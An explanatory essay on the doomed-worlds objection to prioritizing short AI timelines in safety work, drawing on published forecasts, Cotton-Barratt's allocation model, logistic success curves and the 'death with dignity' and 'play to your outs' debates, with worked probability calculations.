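# The doomed-worlds objection to prioritizing short AI timelines

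## The case for prioritizing short timelines and the objection to it

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, above all a permanent loss of human control over the future. People in the field disagree about timelines, meaning how long it will be until transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by taking over if its goals conflict with human ones, or by doubling the pace of research. Many people in the field argue for prioritizing scenarios where it arrives within a few years. The doomed-worlds objection is that if it arrives very early, everyone may be so unprepared that extra work hardly changes the outcome, and that the same work would do more good in scenarios where it arrives somewhat later.

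In this debate, a world is one possible course of events, such as one in which transformative AI arrives in 2028. Transformative AI arrives within about three years in short-timeline worlds, in about five to ten years in intermediate-timeline worlds, and later still in long-timeline worlds, though these boundaries are loose. A world's baseline survival chance is the chance that it avoids AI catastrophe without the extra effort under discussion, taking into account whatever other people will do anyway. Leverage is how much a unit of effort improves the expected outcome if a particular world turns out to be the actual one. A doomed world is one whose baseline survival chance is so low that feasible extra effort would hardly improve its chance of survival.

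If a world has probability p and effort in it has leverage L, a unit of effort aimed at that world has an expected value of p × L, plus the value of whatever the work achieves in other worlds. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney poses a question about each factor: which timelines are more likely, and in which of them people can have more impact. He observes that the question about likelihood has received far more attention. The doomed-worlds objection is an answer to the question about impact, but it also depends on some view of the probabilities.

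### How uncertain the dates are

A forecaster's timelines are a probability distribution over arrival dates, and even forecasters known for early dates have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. In March 2026, his distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028. But he gave only a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gave 35% to the following term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

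The philosopher Toby Ord expects a later arrival. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview of July 2, 2026, he told Wiblin that his median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science, but that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. Earlier that year he had given an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. Kokotajlo is forecasting a slightly different event, and his median is eight years earlier, but much of his range falls inside Ord's.

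*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again and made clear that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

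A larger revision came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI models. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human research team working without AI. They also put a 35 to 65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had given essentially the same milestone a 28% chance, with an extra year allowed.

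The central evidence for short timelines is hard for an outsider to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI, which published richer data on its own models, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar metric. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The recent record counts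 against the sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

On balance, the probability of short timelines looks higher than it did in the spring, though it is unclear by how much. The objection depends on the probability being spread over a range of dates, and it still is. Even the November figures leave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives in 2028 or later, and in Ord's July view, half the probability still lies beyond 2038.

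### Why early arrival might deserve extra weight

The argument for prioritizing short timelines predates current forecasts. When almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive late than early, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* whether work on the early case could still be worth more, and gave two reasons why it could.

He called one reason nearsightedness. People have a better idea of what will be useful if AI arrives soon, because the companies, techniques and governments involved will resemble the ones they already know. The other reason was diminishing returns. An extra year of work on a problem tends to achieve less when a lot of other work is done on it. Many more people, in a richer world, will have had time to work on making AI safe if it arrives late. If it arrives early, only those already in a position to act can help, so each of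 them does a larger share of the total work.

He then put both reasons into a model. Let S be the problem of AI that comes soon and L the problem of AI that comes later. The value of a little extra work on either is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Since nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the total resources devoted to it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so that a single extra researcher-year is worth less in proportion to the total. With p for probability, n for how relevant present work is, and r for total resources, the comparison comes out as

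v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)].

The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that the soon problem was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that total resources for the later problem would be ten times as large. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable, even though it was unlikely to be needed.

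He acknowledged that the result is fragile. Only five people estimated the ratio of resources, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, work on the later problem comes out ahead by a factor of two. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work in future, also put the later problem ahead, by about 50%. He thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude.

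His figures are also hard to apply to the present dispute because "soon" meant within two decades of 2015, which includes every short-timeline world and most of the intermediate ones. The figures therefore don't show whether to prioritize 2028 over 2034. His reasoning still applies, since he allowed for a different cut-off. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by 2028 than by 2034, and the world of 2028 is easier to foresee.

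Advocates of short timelines usually add that the risk is higher when there is less time to prepare. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance of arriving later, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes six percentage points to the overall risk and later arrival four, although later arrival is four times as likely. Delaney calls this consideration "firefighting" and limits it to people who think the overall risk of catastrophe is quite low.

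### The objection in four premises

Cotton-Barratt's formula has no term for how good the chances are to begin with. If success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of resources, an extra researcher-year always achieves most where the least work has gone before, however hopeless the case. That cannot be right all the way down. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the line has to flatten out somewhere near the bottom, and the doomed-worlds objection places short-timeline worlds on the flat part. Its steps are these:

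1. Short-timeline worlds have a very low baseline survival chance.
2. Where the baseline survival chance is very low, extra effort raises it little.
3. Some later worlds have middling baseline survival chances.
4. The neglectedness and the probability of short-timeline worlds do not make up the difference.

Conclusion: effort should shift from short-timeline worlds toward intermediate-timeline worlds.

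Premise 1 is about how prepared the world actually is, and several of the people who expect AI soonest come close to affirming it. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they are weaker than the premise. A world with an even chance of catastrophe is in an extremely bad position, but it still has the middling chance of survival that premise 3 describes. The objection works only if the chance of survival in short-timeline worlds is perhaps a few in a hundred.

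Premise 2, which concerns how the chance of success depends on effort, is usually supported by a logistic model. In this model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The premise can be disputed, because one well-placed intervention could in principle raise a 1% chance to 5%. Someone who believes in such interventions can accept that success is very unlikely in early worlds and still want to work on them.

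The flat top of the curve matters for premise 3 because a world with decades to prepare might already be nearly safe, in which case extra effort would add little there too. This is one reason the conclusion is to prioritize intermediate timelines rather than the longest ones. But if worlds with intermediate timelines are as doomed as those with short ones, moving effort to them gains nothing.

The conclusion depends on the weighing in premise 4. Neglectedness is how little effort others put into a problem. The more neglected the problem, the more one extra person adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a short timeline has a 40% probability and an intermediate one 30%. A project could raise the chance of survival from 2% to 2.2% in the short case, or from 40% to 41% in the intermediate case. Its expected contribution is 0.08 percentage points if its staff aim at the short case and 0.3 if they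 aim at the intermediate one, so they should aim at the intermediate case. Now suppose so few others are preparing for early arrival that the project would do five times as much in the short case, raising the chance from 2% to 3%. Its expected contribution there becomes 0.4 points, so the staff should aim at the short case instead. Someone can therefore accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

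Both sides agree that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. Advocates of prioritizing short timelines argue that a higher risk leaves more to reduce. Objectors accept this up to a point, but argue that once catastrophe is close to certain, people can do less to change the outcome as the danger grows. Delaney's list includes both firefighting, for people who think catastrophe is unlikely, and a case for prioritizing longer timelines, for people who think it is very likely. Much of the disagreement about which timelines to prioritize may therefore be a disagreement about how likely catastrophe is.

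### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

The objection doesn't depend on doubting the early forecasts, though someone who says "work on later timelines" can sound like a doubter. Naam's criticism of the forecasts is about probability, and doesn't change how much leverage work would have in a 2028 world. A person could also accept every date in the November update and still press the objection, on the ground that little can be done in the likeliest world. The probabilities enter only through premise 4, though extreme ones can settle the matter. Anyone who was 95% sure of arrival by 2028 would give later arrival a probability of at most 5%, so work aimed at later worlds would need enormously more leverage to compete.

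The conclusion is about where the next person or grant should go, so it does not imply abandoning short-timeline worlds. It also rests on averages that hide large differences between projects. Cotton-Barratt noted in his own comparison that an unusually good opportunity on one side often beats a typical one on the other. He suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival, rather than dropping one or looking for a single strategy that handles both. Mowshowitz similarly rejects any plan that assumes more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that relies entirely on 2027 with no fallback if events take longer.

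It is also unclear how the field currently divides its effort between short and long timelines. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that early scenarios were getting too little, partly because people dislike spending years on a possibility that will probably look silly in hindsight. The mood in late 2026 is very different, but Delaney still lists this division as something that would be interesting to analyse. Without knowing it, one can use the objection to decide where the next unit of effort should go, but not to estimate how much effort should move.

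## The success curve: how far extra effort moves a poor chance

Premise 2, that extra effort hardly raises a very low survival chance, is a claim about the success curve, the function from total effort or preparation to the chance of success. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − t)))

Here p is the chance of success, x is how much preparation people achieve, and t is how much they need. The chance is 50% when x equals t, 1% when x is 4.6 units below t, and 99% when x is 4.6 units above t. The units are arbitrary, since preparation has no natural measure.

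The model is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging the formula gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(x − t),

so the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is just x − t. Each unit of preparation adds one to the log-odds wherever the world starts, which multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Doubling the odds takes 0.69 units, whether the world begins at 1% or at 50%.

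The gain in probability does depend on the starting point. Differentiating the curve gives e^(−(x − t)) / (1 + e^(−(x − t)))². One factor of this is p, and the factor that remains is 1 − p, so

dp/dx = p(1 − p).

This slope is greatest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25. When p is small, 1 − p is close to one, so the slope is close to p. A little extra preparation therefore raises the chance of success about a ninth as much in a world with a 1% chance as in one with a 10% chance, and about a twenty-fifth as much as in one with a 50% chance.

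Larger steps follow a similar pattern. Suppose some piece of work doubles the odds of success:

| Chance before | Odds before | Chance after doubling | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A doubling raises a chance of success p by p(1 − p)/(1 + p). The gain is greatest at p = √2 − 1, or about 41%, where a doubling raises the chance to about 59%, crossing the steep middle of the curve.

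Extra effort changes the chance of success as little in nearly safe worlds as in nearly lost ones, because the curve's slope is the same at 99% as at 1%. A doubling from 99% gains only half as much as a doubling from 1% because the first moves away from the steep middle of the curve and the second moves towards it. The doubling that takes 98% to 99% gains one point, the same as the doubling that takes 1% to 2%.

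An intervention that raised a 1% chance to 5% would multiply the odds of success by a little more than five. On a logistic curve, the same step would raise a 40% chance to 78%. Anyone who wants to aim such an intervention at short-timeline worlds therefore has to explain why it would be less powerful, or less needed, in worlds with longer timelines.

Premise 2 is also about modest amounts of effort. Doubling the odds of success three times adds 6 percentage points to a 1% chance and 44 points to a 40% chance. Doubling them seven times adds 55 and 59 points, so an actor able to do that would have little reason to prefer the middling world. Hardly any researcher or grant-maker works on that scale, though a government able to delay the whole transition might. A unit of preparation also differs from a unit of effort, since one more researcher-year may raise x further in a more neglected world.

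### Log-odds as a way of keeping score

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the curve to a hopeless project in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), an invented conversation about computer security. A start-up wants to build drones that trade goods in countries with weak markets, and its head, Mr. Topaz, dismisses the worry that someone could trick the drones into handing out money. Amber, an investor, asks a security expert named Coral to help, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

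Coral replies that effort in such a case doesn't add percentage points. She puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1. With a few tactful tips she might quintuple Mr. Topaz's chances, to 200,000 to 1 against, but the probability would still round to 0.0%. She thinks it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80% if the fundamentals gave a project a 15% chance. The formula supports this, since multiplying the odds by five raises a 15% chance to 47%, a gain of 32 points, but raises Mr. Topaz's chance by only 0.0004 of a point.

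Coral advises triage, telling Amber that the countries in question need drones from a project with somebody else in charge. The doomed-worlds objection applies the same reasoning to arrival dates instead of companies. Damage is also hard to notice when the chance of success is already close to zero. Coral says that if a competitor made Mr. Topaz rush, his chance could fall by a factor of ten but round to 0.0% both before and after. By the same reasoning, a project that helps in intermediate-timeline worlds and does some harm in doomed ones could still be well worth funding.

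But Yudkowsky's example starts at one in a million, where the curve is extremely flat. Coral's fivefold increase in the odds would raise a 1% chance of survival to 4.8%. Few people would dismiss a gain of nearly four percentage points, so the dialogue makes premise 2 look more decisive than it is at the odds people in the timelines debate usually have in mind.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was describing humanity's prospects much as Coral describes Mr. Topaz's. In a post that April about "death with dignity", he proposed measuring dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, the scale on which the logistic curve becomes a straight line. A project that doubles the odds of survival earns one bit of dignity, even if the chance is so small that he wrote it as 0% both before and after. Readers couldn't tell whether he meant something like one in a thousand or something far smaller. In *Don't die with dignity;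 instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the aim of maximizing log-odds but objected to the "death with dignity" mindset, preferring that of a card player looking for outs, the draws that could still win.

If log-odds were the real goal, the doomed-worlds objection would disappear. A bit of log-odds gained in a doomed world would count as much as one gained in an undecided world, so nobody would have a reason to shift effort from one to the other. One reader of the 2022 post showed why log-odds can't be the real goal. Suppose a plan has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance of survival is 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5% under another plan. But the first plan's average log-odds equal those of a certain 0.32% chance, so a planner who maximized average log-odds would choose the second plan, even though humanity is more likely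 to die under it.

Yudkowsky replied that in the long run people should aim to raise the absolute probability of success. He compared log-odds to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, because he does better by accumulating fractional gains. Similarly, he argued, it makes sense to pursue log-odds if people expect more opportunities to improve the odds a little and none to win all at once, at least until the chance is past the flat part of the curve.

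Small gains do compound, and ten doublings of the odds raise a 0.1% chance of survival to 51%. But the reader answered that someone who really expected such gains should already think survival likely. By the same reasoning, if others are going to supply nine of those doublings, the baseline chance is 34% and the world is not doomed. If they aren't, one doubling adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Log-odds are a reasonable way to track progress within one world, but anyone dividing effort between possible AI arrival dates has to convert them back into probabilities.

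### A threshold and some luck

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with most of the factual claims in Yudkowsky's 2022 post but liked the idea of valuing actions by log-odds. In the comments, he outlined how a logistic curve could arise. Suppose that solving alignment requires research of at least quality t, and that the quality achieved is x + ε, where x is the average, which effort can shift, and ε is luck. Humanity succeeds if ε exceeds t − x. If ε follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − t))). Each unit increase in x then adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, whatever the value of t.

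A little more preparation changes the outcome only when humanity would otherwise have fallen just short, and the slope, p(1 − p), measures how common those cases are. In a world with a 1% chance of success, a little more preparation rarely helps because humanity misses the threshold by a wide margin in nearly all the ways events could unfold.

Christiano illustrated the point with his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He imagined a spectacular research success, such as a practical method for understanding what an AI model knows about the world. In his illustrative figures, this might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The odds of success would slightly more than double in both cases, from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1 for Christiano and from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 49 for Yudkowsky. But the probability of success would rise by ten percentage points for Christiano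 and one for Yudkowsky. Christiano thought they could mostly agree on how much a result helps with the problem, and that their real disagreement was over how far humanity is doomed regardless.

Another participant compared this to guessing the combination of a lock. Learning the first digit multiplies the chance of a correct guess by ten, however many dials there are. With three dials, the chance rises from 0.1% to 1%; with ten, it rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion. Two researchers could likewise fully agree about the merits of a technique but disagree about whether to prepare it for 2028, because they assume different initial chances of success on the curve.

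Christiano gives a further reason for favoring log-odds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argues that pessimists are tempted to plan around a specific piece of luck, but that even if alignment turns out to be easy, they will probably have guessed wrongly about how. He considers improving the log-odds generally a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks. Coral also warns Amber against planning around assumed luck. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of one in a thousand.

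ε can stand for ignorance as well as luck, and the extent of the ignorance determines how steep the curve is. To put a figure on the ignorance that Cotton-Barratt described, suppose there is an 80% chance that the resources needed lie between a ninth of some central estimate and nine times that estimate. With a logistic distribution over the logarithm of the requirement, the odds of success then equal total resources divided by the central estimate. A 1% chance of success means that humanity has about a hundredth of the resources it probably needs, and a 40% chance means that it has two-thirds. Getting from the first position to the second takes 66 times the resources.

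This is a problem for the objection, because premise 1 puts short-timeline worlds near the bottom of the curve and premise 3 puts some later worlds near the middle. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected a tenfold increase in resources over a much longer gap than 2028 to 2034, and even that would raise a 1% chance only to 9%. An objector could answer that people know the difficulty more precisely than the curve assumes. If the 80% range ran from a third of the central estimate to three times it, the odds would grow with the square of resources, and a tenfold increase would raise 1% to 50%. Or the objector could say that extra years do more than add researchers, for instance by giving governments time to act or letting one result build on another. Either answer could be right, but without one of them it is hard to hold that the world is doomed at one date and has a middling chance a few years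 later.

### Other curves

People use a logistic curve largely for convenience. In the 2020 blog post *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes looked for a scale on which every step of risk reduction would deserve the same resources. He noted that nearly all of the logistic curve's rise is between log-odds of −5 and 5, or chances of 0.7% and 99.3%. But he reported that statisticians use log-odds mostly because the mathematics is tidy, and he quoted Paul Allison's caution that this doesn't make them a more realistic description of the world than the alternatives.

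In Christiano's derivation, a different distribution for ε gives a different success curve. Some of the alternatives are much harsher on poor chances than others. This table gives the slope at several chances of success as a percentage of the same curve's steepest slope:

| Chance of success | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.7% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
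| 10% | 44.0% | 36.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 25.9% | 19.0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 100% |

The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but extreme values are far more common. These heavy tails keep the chance of success from collapsing as the shortfall grows. They don't favour work on desperate cases, however, because a world has to be extremely far from the threshold before its chance is as low as 1%, and at that distance one more step makes almost no difference. With normally distributed luck, a 1% world is only 2.3 standard deviations short. The same small step raises the chance of success 15 times as much from 50% as from 1% on the normal curve, 25 times as much on the logistic and about 1,000 times as much on the Cauchy. On a straight line, which is what Cotton-Barratt assumed, a step helps equally from any starting chance above zero.

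Premise 2 is false on some plausible curves. Suppose safety research consists of many independent projects, any one of which might find something that suffices on its own. The chance of success is then p = 1 − e^(−cx), where x is effort and c is the rate at which effort produces such a find. The slope is c(1 − p), so the curve is steepest when the chance of success is zero.

Howes starts from a related model, developed by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in which a disaster causes extinction only if it gets past several layers of defence. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of getting past each layer. Extra work therefore reduces the risk most when extinction is most likely. Adding an independent layer that stops one disaster in ten would cut a 99% risk by about ten percentage points, to 89%, but a 50% risk by only five, to 45%.

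He then considers several separate dangers, all of which humanity has to avoid. The chance of survival is now the product of the chances of avoiding each one, so extra effort again does little in worlds where survival is unlikely. If there are three independent dangers and humanity has a 20% chance of avoiding each, its overall chance of survival is 0.8%, and doubling the odds of avoiding one of them raises that to 1.3%. If the chance of avoiding each is 80%, the same improvement raises the overall chance from 51% to 57%.

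Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about which of these structures is closer to the truth. People who think a safe transition needs competent companies, sound techniques and a functioning government all at once will expect isolated improvements to achieve little in a hurried world, while those who see a new monitoring system or an emergency halt as a separate second chance will expect such improvements to help a lot. The weak point in the optimistic view is its assumption that the second chance is independent, because if AI arrives very early, the same shortage of time is likely to have weakened every safeguard.

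Nobody has measured the real curve, because fitting one would require many AI transitions at different levels of preparation, and none has happened yet. The inputs are also judgements, since no test can show whether a world's baseline survival chance is 1% or 5%. In all the bell-shaped models, a small step of extra effort helps less at 1% than at 10%, and less at 10% than at 50%. But the size of the penalty differs between models, and premise 4 depends on it, because neglectedness could easily make up for a factor of two but probably not for a factor of a thousand.

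The slope of the success curve also doesn't measure how much survival is worth. Howes notes that if a danger recurs every year, halving a yearly risk of 50% adds two years of expected survival, while halving a yearly risk of 1% adds a hundred. A world that survives the arrival of transformative AI but remains just as dangerous afterwards gains less than one that becomes secure. If short-timeline worlds are more likely to remain dangerous, their leverage is lower than p(1 − p) suggests.

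### What an average chance hides

"A world where transformative AI arrives in 2028" covers many possible cases. Alignment might turn out to be easy or nearly impossible, and the leading company might be careful or reckless. A forecaster who gives such a world a 10% chance of survival is averaging over all these cases, and the average does not determine how far extra effort could raise that chance.

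Let m be the mean chance of survival across the cases, and suppose that a unit of preparation moves each case along a logistic curve. Mean leverage per unit of preparation is the mean of p(1 − p), which is the mean of p minus the mean of p². Since the mean of p² equals m² plus the variance of p,

mean leverage = m(1 − m) − Var(p).

The first term is the slope one would calculate by treating the average as a single case. Any variation between the cases reduces it.

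If every case has a 10% chance of going well, the variance is zero and the mean leverage is 0.09, which leaves a fair amount of room for extra effort to help. If 10% of cases are certain to go well and the rest are certain to go badly, the mean chance is still 10%, but the variance is 0.09 and the mean leverage is zero. Most realistic distributions lie between these two. For example, if four cases in five have a 1% chance and the fifth has a 46% chance, the mean is again 10%, but the mean leverage is 0.058, and 86% of it comes from the fifth case.

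Uncertainty about who is right has the same effect. Suppose someone gives even odds to Christiano's two illustrative figures for the chance of success, 80% and 1%. Their expected leverage is 0.085, the average of the leverage under each view, and 94% of it comes from the possibility that Christiano is right. Reading the curve at their overall chance of success, about 40%, would wrongly give 0.24, which is close to the maximum. So a person who thinks doom very likely, but isn't sure of it, should usually choose work that would help if the pessimistic view is mistaken.

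The formula can strengthen the doomed-worlds objection. A fairly hopeful forecast for 2028 may rest entirely on the possibility that AI is easy to align by default. Extra effort would then make no difference, because the worlds where alignment is easy would survive without it and the rest would be lost anyway. But the formula is equally damaging to premise 3. A 50% chance of survival in 2034 might also be an average over worlds that are safe or lost regardless of effort, and then moving effort there would gain nothing. To defend premise 3, an objector has to show that effort could change the outcome in many later worlds, and a middling average chance of survival is not enough to show that.

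## Playing to your outs: planning for the cases that can still be won

A card player who is losing can ask which draws would still win the game and then play as though one of them were coming. Some people who think AI catastrophe is very likely plan similarly. They imagine the ways humanity might survive, notice that transformative AI arrives late in most of them, and conclude that they should prepare for late arrival. The doomed-worlds objection also shifts effort towards later dates, but the two arguments differ at one step and can lead to different dates.

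### Outs in a card game

Jeffrey Ladish proposed the comparison in 2022 in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, his reply to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. Eli Rose had told him how *Magic: The Gathering* players handle a position they will probably lose. In this game, each player draws cards and uses them to reduce the other's life points to zero. A player who is behind may want to limit the losses and take small gains, but someone far enough behind will almost always lose that way. It is better to work out what could still turn the game around, such as drawing a particular card or the opponent failing to draw one, and to plan for one of those chances even if it is remote.

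Suppose a player has one more draw before certain defeat. The opponent has five life points, and two of the forty cards left in the player's deck deal three points of damage each. If the player attacks now with their last creature, which deals two points, they have a 5% chance of drawing one of those cards and winning. The attack leaves them without a defender, but that doesn't matter because the other 38 draws lose anyway. This reasoning is sound only if the cases the player ignores really are lost. If careful defence had a 30% chance of saving the game, the same attack would be a mistake.

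Ladish thought that playing to your outs was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's. But to him, "dying with dignity" suggested a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, whereas a player looking for outs stays careful and engaged until the game ends. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was counterproductive for him personally, but not very confident that his own would be a good replacement for people in general.

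He also warned that reality is far more complicated than *Magic*, so nobody can just wait for a particular card. Playing to one's outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them, such as alignment strategies that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would give researchers more time. In the comments he admitted that he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things he thought an out might require and hoping that somebody would find one.

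### From survival to late arrival

Ladish's post has little to do with when AI arrives. Delaney connects the two in his 2026 list of reasons to act on longer timelines. He suggests that if catastrophe is very likely, the worlds where humanity survives might tend to be those with long timelines, and investing in those worlds might achieve more.

The step from survival to long timelines applies Bayes' rule. Let q be the probability of a world and p the baseline chance that humanity survives in it. The probability that this world is the actual one and humanity survives is q × p. Dividing that by the overall chance of survival gives the probability of the world given survival. The table shows this calculation for three worlds with invented figures.

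| World | Probability (q) | Baseline survival chance (p) | Probability given survival | Share of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 2% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Middle | 35% | 40% | 29% | 60% |
| Late | 40% | 85% | 70% | 36.5% |

The overall chance of survival is 48.5%. The early world contributes half a percentage point, the middle world 14 points and the late world 34. Late arrival is 1.6 times as likely as early arrival before anyone knows the outcome, but 68 times as likely given survival, because humanity is 42.5 times as likely to survive in the late world as in the early one. Someone planning for the world survivors would most likely be in would therefore plan for late arrival.

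But most survivors in the late world would have survived without help. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so the expected benefit of a little extra preparation in each world is proportional to q × p × (1 − p). This is 0.0049 for the early world, 0.084 for the middle one and 0.051 for the late one. The last column of the table shows these figures as shares of the total. The middle world has 60% of the leverage, so by this measure it deserves the most attention.

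The two columns have a simple relation. If a world's survival weight is q × p, then

leverage weight = survival weight × (1 − p).

The factor 1 − p is the chance that the world is lost without the extra effort, and so measures the room for improvement. It is 0.60 in the middle world and 0.15 in the late one. The late world has 2.4 times the survival weight of the middle one, but the middle world has four times as much room for improvement, so it has more leverage. If the late world were certain to survive, its probability given survival would rise to 73%, but its leverage would fall to zero.

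The middle world's share of the benefit is slightly higher for larger efforts. A programme that doubled the odds of survival in all three worlds would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival through the early world, 6.0 through the middle world and 2.8 through the late one, so the middle world would account for 65% of the benefit.

### When planning for survival is a good shortcut

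The two weightings nearly agree if every world is close to lost. Suppose the same three worlds have survival chances of 0.1%, 2% and 10%. Their probabilities given survival are 0.5%, 14.8% and 84.7%, and their shares of leverage are 0.6%, 15.9% and 83.5%. The factor 1 − p is at least 0.9 in every world, so multiplying by it changes the weights very little. Someone this pessimistic can plan for the world that survivors would probably be in, with almost no error.

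Delaney limits the argument to people who think catastrophe is very likely, and the formula shows why he has to. If humanity survives more often in worlds where AI arrives late, then survival is evidence of late arrival, whatever the overall level of risk. But that evidence also shows where effort would help only when the risk is high in both early and late worlds.

Even when overall risk is high, the most likely surviving world may not be the best one to plan for, because it may be a late world that is nearly safe. Suppose someone gives early arrival an 80% probability, with a 1% chance of survival; intermediate arrival 15%, with a 20% chance of survival; and late arrival 5%, with a 95% chance of survival. This person thinks catastrophe is more than 91% likely. Given survival, late arrival is the most probable case, at 56%. But the late world has only 7% of the leverage, compared with 23%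 for the early world and 70% for the intermediate one, so effort aimed at the late world would achieve the least.

Delaney's "firefighting" argument for short timelines takes the opposite approach. It weights each world by its contribution to the overall risk, q × (1 − p), and omits the factor p, which is a good approximation if every world is nearly safe. Applied to the worlds in the table, it gives the early world 48% of the weight and the late world 12%. So the same beliefs can seem to support planning for early, middle or late arrival, depending on whether a planner looks at catastrophes, leverage or survivors.

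Omitting p matters even at moderate levels of risk. In the earlier firefighting example, with a 30% risk from early arrival and a 5% risk from later arrival, the early case accounts for 60% of the risk but only 52.5% of the leverage, so it is preferable by a much smaller margin than its share of the risk suggests.

Delaney adds the caveat that people should in theory weight the impact of their actions in each timeline by that timeline's likelihood. The product q × p × (1 − p) does this for a unit of preparation but not for a unit of effort, because the same effort may produce more preparation in one world than in another.

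The doomed-worlds objection's advice to favour intermediate timelines over long ones makes sense only if long-timeline worlds are already fairly safe. A pessimist who thinks humanity has only a 10% chance even if AI arrives late should, by the same calculation, plan for the latest worlds rather than the intermediate ones, unless present work would be much less useful there.

### Comfortable improbabilities

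Planning for the cases where humanity survives also selects for much besides late AI arrival, including easy alignment. Suppose alignment has a 10% chance of being easy and a 90% chance of being hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 95% if it is easy and 5% if it is hard. Given survival, there is a 68% chance that alignment was easy. But the success curve is equally steep at 95% and 5%, so a little extra work raises the chance of survival by the same amount in either case, and the hard case keeps 90% of the leverage. A planner who pictures the cases where humanity survives and copies what would have worked in them will mostly prepare for easy alignment.

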